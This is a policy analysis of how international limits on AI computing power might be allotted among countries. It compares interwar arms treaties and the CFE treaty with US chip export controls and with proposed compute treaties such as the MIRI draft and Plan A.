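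Cecil called the discussion of war potential one of the most "fruitless" possible, because strength in war depended on population and resources, which no agreement could reduce. He wanted to limit only forces that could attack at short notice. He expected each government to care mainly about "the armaments of the country next door". If he was right, even a perfect formula would have helped little, because a government that felt threatened by one neighbour would not accept a figure derived from worldwide averages.

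The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, nevertheless got the idea onto the agenda in May 1926. The New Zealand Times' *Disarmament No Nearer* (1926), relaying a London newspaper, lists Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy among his supporters and attributes Italy's vote to its opposition to any control of armaments. By October the commission had reportedly endorsed the French view over British and American objections (New Zealand Herald, *Disarmament Report*, 1926).

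France's calculations suggest how governments would have used a formula. In 1926, French officials started with 211,000 German career soldiers, more than half of them police and gendarmes. They deducted the men busy with training, which left 202,000, and concluded that France needed at least as many trained men at home. Under a planned system of one-year service, France would have 250,000 conscripts at a time, but half would still be in training, leaving it 77,000 trained men short. Adding that shortfall to the 250,000 conscripts gave a total of 327,000 men.

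The officials then pointed out that conscripts were inferior to career soldiers, and that France sometimes had to send troops overseas. They decided the true minimum was 384,000, the number already stationed in France. The calculation included German police but left out French gendarmes and the trained reserves that made up most of the five million men France could mobilise.

Chirouf concludes that the French military designed its principles to shield its forces from disarmament. The calculation supports this, but Britain also bargained over what to count. In 1928 it agreed to exclude trained reserves from the limits on armies, and in return France accepted limits on certain types of warship.

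The commission had meanwhile found a way to proceed without a formula. At France's suggestion, each country would propose and justify its own limit, and the conference would then decide whether to ask for more. The League of Nations (1930) draft convention contains tables for the maximum number of troops but leaves the conference to fill in the numbers. France announced in 1931 that it could make no further cuts unless other powers guaranteed its security, and called the differences in countries' geography and circumstances the "chief obstacle" to reducing armaments together (Time's *Arms and the French*). The conference opened in February 1932 and failed to agree on any figures.

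### Equal ceilings and zones in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, set equal limits for two groups of states, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, instead of using a formula. It covered tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty text published by the OSCE, the European security organisation, gives combined totals that include 60,000 armoured combat vehicles and 13,600 combat aircraft. Each group could have half of each total, including 20,000 tanks.

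Equal ceilings required steep reductions from the Soviet Union and few from NATO, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. The entry adds that this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The stronger side gave up its lead only when its alliance was already falling apart, whereas at Washington the weaker power had accepted a permanent second place.

The treaty also barred any one state from holding more than about a third of the equipment in the whole treaty area, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal*, which reproduces the US government's explanation to the Senate. One-third of 40,000 tanks is about 13,300, so the Soviet Union, which could otherwise have taken its group's entire allowance of 20,000, had to leave roughly a third of it to its allies.

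Negotiators also divided the area into zones, each with its own ceiling. According to the letter, they wanted to thin out forces along the central front without letting equipment pile up in the north and south. Each group could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units in the central zone, which included Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and 4,700 on the flanks. Some equipment also had to stay in storage. Of each group's 20,000 tanks, no more than 16,500 could be in active units (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). A government planning a surprise attack would first have had to move its tanks or take them out of storage, giving the other side a chance to notice.

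The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In May 1992, the Soviet successor states signed an agreement in Tashkent to divide the Soviet allowance among themselves, which preserved the treaty. But several former Warsaw Pact members later joined NATO, so the treaty's balance between the two groups no longer matched the balance of power in Europe. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

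### Ratios, formulas and zones

Governments accept a ratio most easily when it barely restricts them at the time. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German navy to 35% of Britain's, although he had recently demanded equality with other European powers. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, Germany needed years of construction to reach 35%, so the limit hardly restricted it at first. Signing also ended Germany's diplomatic isolation and weakened British cooperation with France. Japan had a similar reason to accept 60% in 1922, when it could not afford to build more, but that reason disappeared as its ambitions grew. The AI computing industry grows so fast that a ratio a government readily accepts could become unacceptable to it much sooner than the naval ratios did.

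Governments that could not agree on a ratio sometimes agreed to give each other advance notice instead. Greece and Turkey had such different coastlines and types of ship that comparing their fleets was nearly impossible. In 1930 they promised to give each other six months' notice before ordering a new warship or starting to build one. Turkey and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement the next year. Neither agreement limited the size of any navy, but both gave each side time to respond to the other's plans, without requiring them to decide how much a coastline should count. Rivals who could not agree on a formula for compute might still agree to give notice of large new data centres.

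Zones were more popular in agreements that both sides negotiated freely. The same study finds that the parties to several interwar settlements chose to demilitarise particular islands, straits and borders rather than limit whole armies. This let each side address the threat that worried it most without accepting a lower rank. But the method depends on distance, because a tank kept far from the front has to travel before it can fight. People can use chips in a distant data centre over a network, so a zone that limited only the location of chips would give a rival much less protection than the zones of 1922 and 1990 did.

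## Has any government already limited AI compute by country?

The United States wrote compute quotas for about 150 countries in January 2025, but it never enforced them. It has since adopted two narrower limits aimed mainly at China, one on sales of certain chips and one on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States set all of these limits unilaterally and did not limit its own compute.

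The US government could limit AI compute by country because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. US export rules cover chips shipped from the United States and chips that foreign factories make with that technology, so the government can require a licence even when a company in India orders chips made in Taiwan.

### Three groups of countries

The quotas were part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in.

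Eighteen allies joined the United States in the top group: ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to buyers outside the group without permission. The bottom group was Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Perkins Coie. The bureau already refused most sales to these countries and left its policy unchanged.

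Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other 17 EU members, such as Poland and Portugal. Each got the same cap of 790 million TPP, which had to last until the end of 2027. That is 50,000 H100s, or about a third of one percent of the world's AI chips as of January 2026.

The cap was only one of several allowances, which the table converts at 15,800 TPP per H100.

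| Allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same country, with the largest possible increase | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

A government could earn an increase of up to 100% by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a broader bargain, in which governments would align their export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

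Companies in the middle group could also apply for approval as "validated end users" if they met strict security requirements. An approved company's allowance did not count towards its country's cap, and several such companies could operate in one country. By 2027 one approved company could have held more than six times the national cap. The cap therefore mainly limited buyers who had not passed an American security review, rather than a country's total compute.

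Cloud companies from the top group could get one approval to build data centres almost anywhere, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The bureau counted only individually licensed chips towards a country's cap, so an American company with 1 million H100e could have installed 70,000 in India, more than India's entire cap.

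These percentages limited where American companies could build but not how much compute they could own, and would have kept more compute in the United States.

### How the bureau chose the numbers

The bureau said it based the allowances for approved companies on an estimate of how many chips a developer would need to train the most advanced models and how fast that number would grow over three years. It set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that estimate, so they rose with it, increasing eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. This was a kind of allocation formula, but it was based on the distance from the leading developers and not on anything about the country where the chips would go.

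The bureau gave reasons for the country cap but no calculation for its size. It wanted to reduce the risk that buyers would divert chips to China and other embargoed countries, and to encourage companies to apply for approval. It also said that users in capped countries would still be able to develop any model short of the frontier.

The cap did not depend on population, economic need or military vulnerability. It allowed about one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. This would be an absurd way to share compute fairly, but it makes more sense as a measure against smuggling. A chip that reaches China is equally useful there whether it came through Malta or India, so the bureau had some reason to limit each country's possible leak to the same size.

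Political judgement mattered more in deciding which countries had a cap at all. To join the top group, a country needed measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. Diplomats could argue endlessly about the second test, as they did about geography at the League of Nations, but the United States avoided this by deciding alone.

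The bureau also avoided a dispute over the baseline by counting chips only from the date the rule took effect, so chips that countries had already bought did not use up any of their cap. It planned to track new chips through the purchase orders that exporters submitted with their licence applications, and to publish running totals. Chips that broke, or that their owners moved or resold, would stop counting. A supplier can do much of this accounting from its own paperwork, without sending inspectors abroad, but it cannot tell from the paperwork whether the chips stayed where the buyer said they would.

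The bureau also restricted exports of trained models, since a country that can copy a finished model needs far fewer chips of its own. Exporters would have needed a licence to export an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bureau would normally have refused licences for countries outside the top group. But it exempted published models and added no restrictions on using American models over the internet. A country at its cap could therefore still use the best AI, but the supplier could cut off its access.

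### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Other chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months. They warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*.

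The companies had a financial interest, but they had found a real weakness. The caps covered only chips subject to US export rules, so a country that had reached its limit could still have bought Chinese chips. How much this would have weakened the caps depended on how many chips Chinese firms could spare for export. Commerce officials evidently took the problem seriously. Nextgov reports that when they dropped the quotas, they also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

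According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, American allies also objected, and the general complaint was that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation. Some allies had a more specific reason for annoyance, because the rule split the EU between the top and middle groups. A German company could generally buy chips without a licence, while its competitor in Poland had to share a national cap.

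On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau called the previous administration's rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something simpler, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

Formally repealing the rule took another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that officials should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the order not to enforce the quotas did count, but that it was too early to review the planned repeal. In February 2026 the bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review, then withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security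 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

The rule on rented compute, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed the old rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the controls on trained models and the approval scheme for data centres. The bureau wrote in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA.

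The episode therefore offers little evidence about how countries behave under a compute quota. Nobody found out whether India would have accepted American security conditions to double its cap, or whether it would have turned to Huawei. The episode does show how easily a government can abandon limits that it imposes alone. The capped countries had promised nothing in return, so Washington could drop the caps without their consent and without losing any commitments from them.

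### Half of American sales

In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on chip sales to China but limited their volume. It had previously refused licences for advanced chips by default. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, it now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

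Shipments of each product to China and Macau can total no more than half of those to US customers. If US customers had received 800,000 H200s, for example, China and Macau together could receive up to 400,000. The bureau wanted to ensure that China's computing capability did not exceed American capability or supply.

Like the Washington naval ratio, this rule ties one country's limit to another country's holdings. But the Washington treaty also fixed the American total, whereas American companies can buy as many H200s as they like, and every two more they buy raises China's limit by one.

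The limit could also stop growing while American compute continues to expand. Only products on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify. As American customers switch to newer chips, their purchases of H200s will slow, and so will the growth of China's allowance. China would then have half as many H200s as the United States and none of the newer American chips. The limit also excludes Chinese-designed chips, so it doesn't fix either country's total compute.

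The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US order for advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as stated in the application.

The buyer in China must screen its own customers to enforce the ban on military use. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this includes customers who would use the chips remotely, such as through a cloud service. The exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. But Chinese companies do much of the screening, and they may find it hard to refuse the Chinese military.

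The 50% figure is a maximum and does not guarantee any sales. The bureau can still refuse a licence, and it expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year. Sales also depend on Chinese companies wanting the chips and their government allowing the imports.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could also get advanced computing power through Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China from the early 2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that rented their chips to Chinese customers, although smugglers probably took some of the chips into China.

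In October 2023 the bureau prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. This plainly covered chips that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought, but it was unclear whether it covered chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese customer. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

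The rule the bureau released on 16 November 2026 explicitly covers renting. It requires a licence once a company based in China or another embargoed country can use more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) at a data centre. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two linked buildings.

The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator needs a licence even though the chips never move, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show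 people.

The bureau can license more than 12 million TPP and has set no total for all Chinese customers, so the figure is not a quota for China. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them needing a licence, though it would struggle to combine the 7,000 chips for one large training run.

The bureau depends on companies to find out who their customers are. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any customer has a Chinese owner, directly or through other companies. If a data centre will not answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement also applies when a data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's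 *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the company that counts as the user may never have had access to the chips.

Location still matters under the new rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. The bureau added a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies it has approved in advance. It set no volume limit for any of these countries.

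The bureau's authority to do this is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. Data centre operators who relied on its earlier advice have reason to disagree, and the dispute shows how much can depend on the phrase "for an entity". A compute treaty would need to state explicitly whose quota a rented chip counts against.

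### Where the chips are, or who uses them

A country's total could change considerably depending on whether a treaty counts chips by location or by who uses them. By one estimate, about a fifth of China's compute is rented abroad. If Chinese companies use the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about 80,000 are in China and 20,000 are elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips by location would record only the 80,000, so China could use 25% more compute than its official total. It could widen that gap by renting more abroad.

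Counting by user would close this gap, and the military case for it is strong because training a model adds to China's capability wherever the chips are. A Chinese company might rent chips abroad for three months to train a model, then copy the model home and keep it after the rental ends.

On the other hand, the government of the country where a data centre stands has physical control over it. In a war, that government could seize the chips or cut off foreign customers, so a country that rented much of its compute could lose access when it most needed it. Chips at home are more dependable, which is some reason to count them more heavily. Location is also easier to check, because a data centre doesn't move but its customers can change every day.

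Each side would probably want to count its rival's compute by a different rule from its own. China would benefit from counting its own companies' compute by location, but would want American companies' foreign data centres counted against the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an American cloud company put up to half of its compute abroad. If a treaty counted only by location, that company could have twice as much compute as appeared in the American total.

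Negotiators could count a rented chip against the quotas of both the host country and the customer's country, so that neither could use renting to evade its limit. But a host such as Malaysia would then use up its quota on foreign customers, and might turn them away or demand a larger one. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could use those figures to help count the chips in Malaysia, but not to identify who was renting them.

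## What do the proposed treaties allot, and to whom?

Researchers and campaigners have published several plans for an international limit on AI compute, three of which are detailed enough to compare. These three mostly set the same limits for everyone, and none gives each country its own quota. They divide up the power to approve training runs, change the limits and punish violators.

The earliest proposed treaty is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture. It is a short text that any state could sign. Miotti's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds a single multinational AI project exempt from the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November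 2025. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers want no one to build AI far more capable than people until there is a known way to control it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario, not a treaty text. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project calls this deal Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen.

| | Miotti's treaty | MIRI draft | Plan A |
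|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Compute used to train any AI system | Size of training runs, and unregistered chip clusters | Capability of AI systems, and some uses of compute |
| Numbers | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22, registration above 16 H100e | A ceiling that rises over time, and worldwide caps by type of use |
| For whom | Every party | Every party | The United States and China, then others |
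| Who changes the limits | A yearly conference, later an agency | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining |
| After a breach | Report to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | Each side can destroy the other's compute |

### One ceiling for every country

In 2023, according to Miotti, the 10^24 FLOP limit was around the compute used to train ChatGPT. By the MIRI draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. MIRI still chose the same figure, to leave a margin in case better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, but it does not adopt that treaty's ratio between national fleets.

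Miotti's treaty would prohibit both civilians and armed forces from possessing or using any AI system above the limit. Read literally, it would outlaw dozens of models already in use, including some that anyone can download. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would let people keep running existing models but would limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

Both treaties would also regulate smaller training runs. Under Miotti's treaty, national governments would require safeguards such as outside audits for systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing. The developer would have to show its code and data. A university in Brazil would therefore need both American and Chinese permission to train a medium-sized model, although the draft allows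 exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The choice of unit matters, as it did with warships. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models with shorter ones. The treaty gives no conversion, so a developer could argue that its 16-bit operations did not count. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

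MIRI also wants to make it impractical to exceed the limit in secret. Any cluster of chips faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% of peak speed the largest unregistered cluster would need about five years to reach the ban:

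16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

The MIRI draft estimates two years because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days on the slower assumptions, or about a week on MIRI's, so it could easily complete a run that requires approval. The protection also weakens quickly as a hidden cluster grows, and with 320 H100s the five years would shrink to three months.

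Plan A would limit AI capability itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes a version in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit. The project team thinks 98.5% of existing chips could be traced. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would continue to train models in these data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop raising the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI systems of that level to work on making more powerful AI safe.

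MIRI's researchers say they would prefer a ceiling on capability, which is closer to what governments worry about, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance, whereas two governments could easily disagree about whether a proposed model would be too capable.

Plan A includes some totals in H100e, but they are worldwide. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, describes three caps on inference that rise as users' privacy protections weaken. At most 100,000 H100e could serve consumers under "zero data retention", a policy of not storing what people send to an AI. The cap would be 100 million H100e with a weaker, probabilistic version of that promise, and 100 billion with no such promise.

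The world had about 15 million H100e in January 2026. The first cap, 100,000 H100e, is less than 1% of that total. The other two are about 7 and 6,700 times the total, so only the first would have restricted anyone then. The first cap is meant to limit how much AI people can run without leaving a record. As the essay describes it, this cap is not divided among countries.

### Who could exceed the limits or change them

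Miotti's companion paper proposes that only one organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), be allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. ("AGI", for artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would bring together scientists from every signatory country to study, without having to race against rivals, how to control very capable AI. It would build such systems once its researchers and world leaders had good evidence that it could do so safely.

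MAGIC would also set and revise the cap for everyone else, so it would control the rule that protected its own monopoly. If MAGIC succeeded, a country's influence within it would probably matter more than the number of chips the country had at home. Miotti does not specify how many scientists each country could send, where the laboratories would be or how members would vote.

The treaty text is looser. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and would negotiate to create an agency that could adjust them. The text has no voting rule. According to a published copy of the full text, the treaty would come into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, even if neither country had any frontier AI developers.

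The MIRI draft is much more specific, and would give nearly all the power to the United States and China, the initial members of its Executive Council. Both would have to agree before the council could act, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. The head of that staff could change the limits alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days. The council could amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties, who could only make recommendations.

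MIRI's researchers defend this as reflecting who holds power over AI, and think a small council could react faster. They expect that other countries with enough leverage might negotiate a seat. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might not even be a party to the treaty because of its disputed status. The draft suggests it could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does with nuclear safeguards.

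Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would spread power more widely. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region, each with one vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the other members could change the limit on training even if the United States and China both objected. This would give smaller countries more reason to join, but it would give less reason to the United States and China, whose participation matters most.

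Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. The plan has no central regulator. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

When the two governments disagreed, they would bargain. The critical essay quotes an example from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban, because safety tests before release would no longer show how the AI might behave later. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. In general, countries in the scenario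 ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout".

### What takes the place of national shares

Neither Miotti's treaty nor the MIRI draft gives any country a share of the world's compute. Supporters' and critics' accounts of Plan A don't describe such shares either. Under all three, much of the allocation would depend on who already had chips and who could buy more.

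Under the MIRI draft, a party could own any number of chips as long as it registered and monitored them, and the treaty's staff would normally approve sales between parties. The council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. The draft has no rule for dividing those chips, so they would presumably go to the highest bidders.

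The United States would therefore keep its lead in the number of chips, but lose much of its lead in training new models. It could also preserve its allies' lead in making chips. Selling chip-making machines to another party would require both council members to agree, so the United States could block sales to China. The draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways to make them. If the council prohibited that research outright, Chinese factories could not catch up by inventing their own methods. The American naval plan of 1921 would similarly have preserved the existing ranking of navies, but Japan at least knew what tonnage it was accepting when it signed the treaty the next year.

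The draft does not limit how many runs a country may conduct, but inspectors must approve medium-sized ones, and either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse a run after approving many others. A government could use this power to ration a rival's research even without an agreed limit.

Plan A may rely partly on auctions. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would limit how fast companies could deploy new compute and robots, auction the permits, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Governments can use an auction to allot permits among companies without a formula. But someone would first have to decide how many permits each government could sell, and that number would work much like a national quota.

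Plan A's supporters recognise that equal limits on capability would not keep two countries equally powerful. In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. To prevent this gap from causing an arms race, the plan would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones monitored by all the parties.

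Other countries would agree to follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and does not say how large each country's share would be.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the clearest national formula in any of these plans, a formula for dividing the agency's costs among members. It is derived from the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. Richer countries would owe more, but paying more would not entitle them to more compute.

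### What would follow a breach

Miotti's treaty would have governments report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. They would settle other disputes by negotiation or any peaceful means they chose. The companion paper proposes sanctions and chip export controls, mainly to persuade countries to join. It also proposes that governments practise shutting AI systems down, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

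Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't resolve the complaint, the accuser could take the case to the council, which could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council could also send inspectors to a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours.

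But every council member would have to agree to an inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would apparently also have to consent to any finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the version with a 15-member council, a simple majority could order an inspection.

The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by letting parties act alone. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centre. The other parties would promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. A party could therefore attack a Chinese data centre without China's consent, although inspecting one would require it. Since both council members have nuclear weapons, the threat of force would probably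 be more credible against weaker countries.

On paper, withdrawal would be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Japan, by contrast, kept its navy when it left the Washington treaty. But a government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply, and MIRI's researchers admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They mention three stronger options: switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, locks that would stop new chips from working unless several parties kept approving their use, and data centres located in other countries, where they could be seized or destroyed.

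Plan A relies on a threat of this kind, which AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would deliberately leave its data centres exposed, so that a government that broke the deal could lose its compute before gaining much from the breach. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would put data centres in Canada, next to the United States, and that American ones would go in Mongolia, on China's border.

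### Would either government accept Plan A?

The critical essay argues that Plan A describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. Agreements between equals usually limit later bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. Under Plan A, the two presidents would have to bargain over every important new technique, which the essay likens to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

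One of the authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had struck the right balance, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone could devise one. The author added that even a loosely structured deal, with open research and the threat of mutual destruction, would significantly improve on the present situation.

The MIRI draft suggests that disputes between the United States and China would be hard to settle under a treaty. It has deadlines, a council and a list of penalties, but each country could still block a decision. Giving other countries the deciding vote would break the deadlock, but according to the essay, neither power is likely to accept that. Plan A makes the problem worse by leaving so much to settle later. Its parties would keep renegotiating what was too dangerous, whereas the naval powers named individual ships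 and fixed tonnages before they signed.

The threat of destruction may also be a poor substitute for a procedure. According to the essay, nuclear deterrence depends partly on clear warning, which radar can provide by detecting missiles after launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI is dangerous. A government could also use the threat for unrelated reasons. China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

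Friedman's main objection is that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on who should gain. Plan A would make AI research public and give Chinese companies time to approach the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but they are the ones Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Better inspections would not help, because they can show whether a country is complying but cannot make the terms acceptable. In September 2026 Trump insisted that America must stay ahead of China, which supports Friedman's claim about Washington.

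According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think China would want a deal because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. When the blog's writer questioned whether China would fall behind, one author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but argued that the United States would then have more reason to.

This explains why one side might usually want a deal, but a treaty requires both sides to want one at the same time. The leading country would have to fear something else more than it fears losing its lead, as Americans feared the cost of a shipbuilding race in 1922. In Plan A, a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it is losing control of AI. Whether the plan is realistic depends largely on whether a president would fear that more than China becoming an equal.

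Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually put the chance of it happening at 3% to 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with narrower commitments, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse and outside help in settling disputes.

### How far governments have gone

The MIRI draft also outlines a gradual approach in which the United States and China would first make joint declarations, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Governments have taken some of the early steps.

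In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. A plan for an incident channel followed in September 2026, and an understanding about human involvement in military operations followed that November. The two countries have not agreed to limit chips or training runs, or even to tell each other how many chips they have or give notice of training runs.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a broader effort, also sets no limits on compute. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

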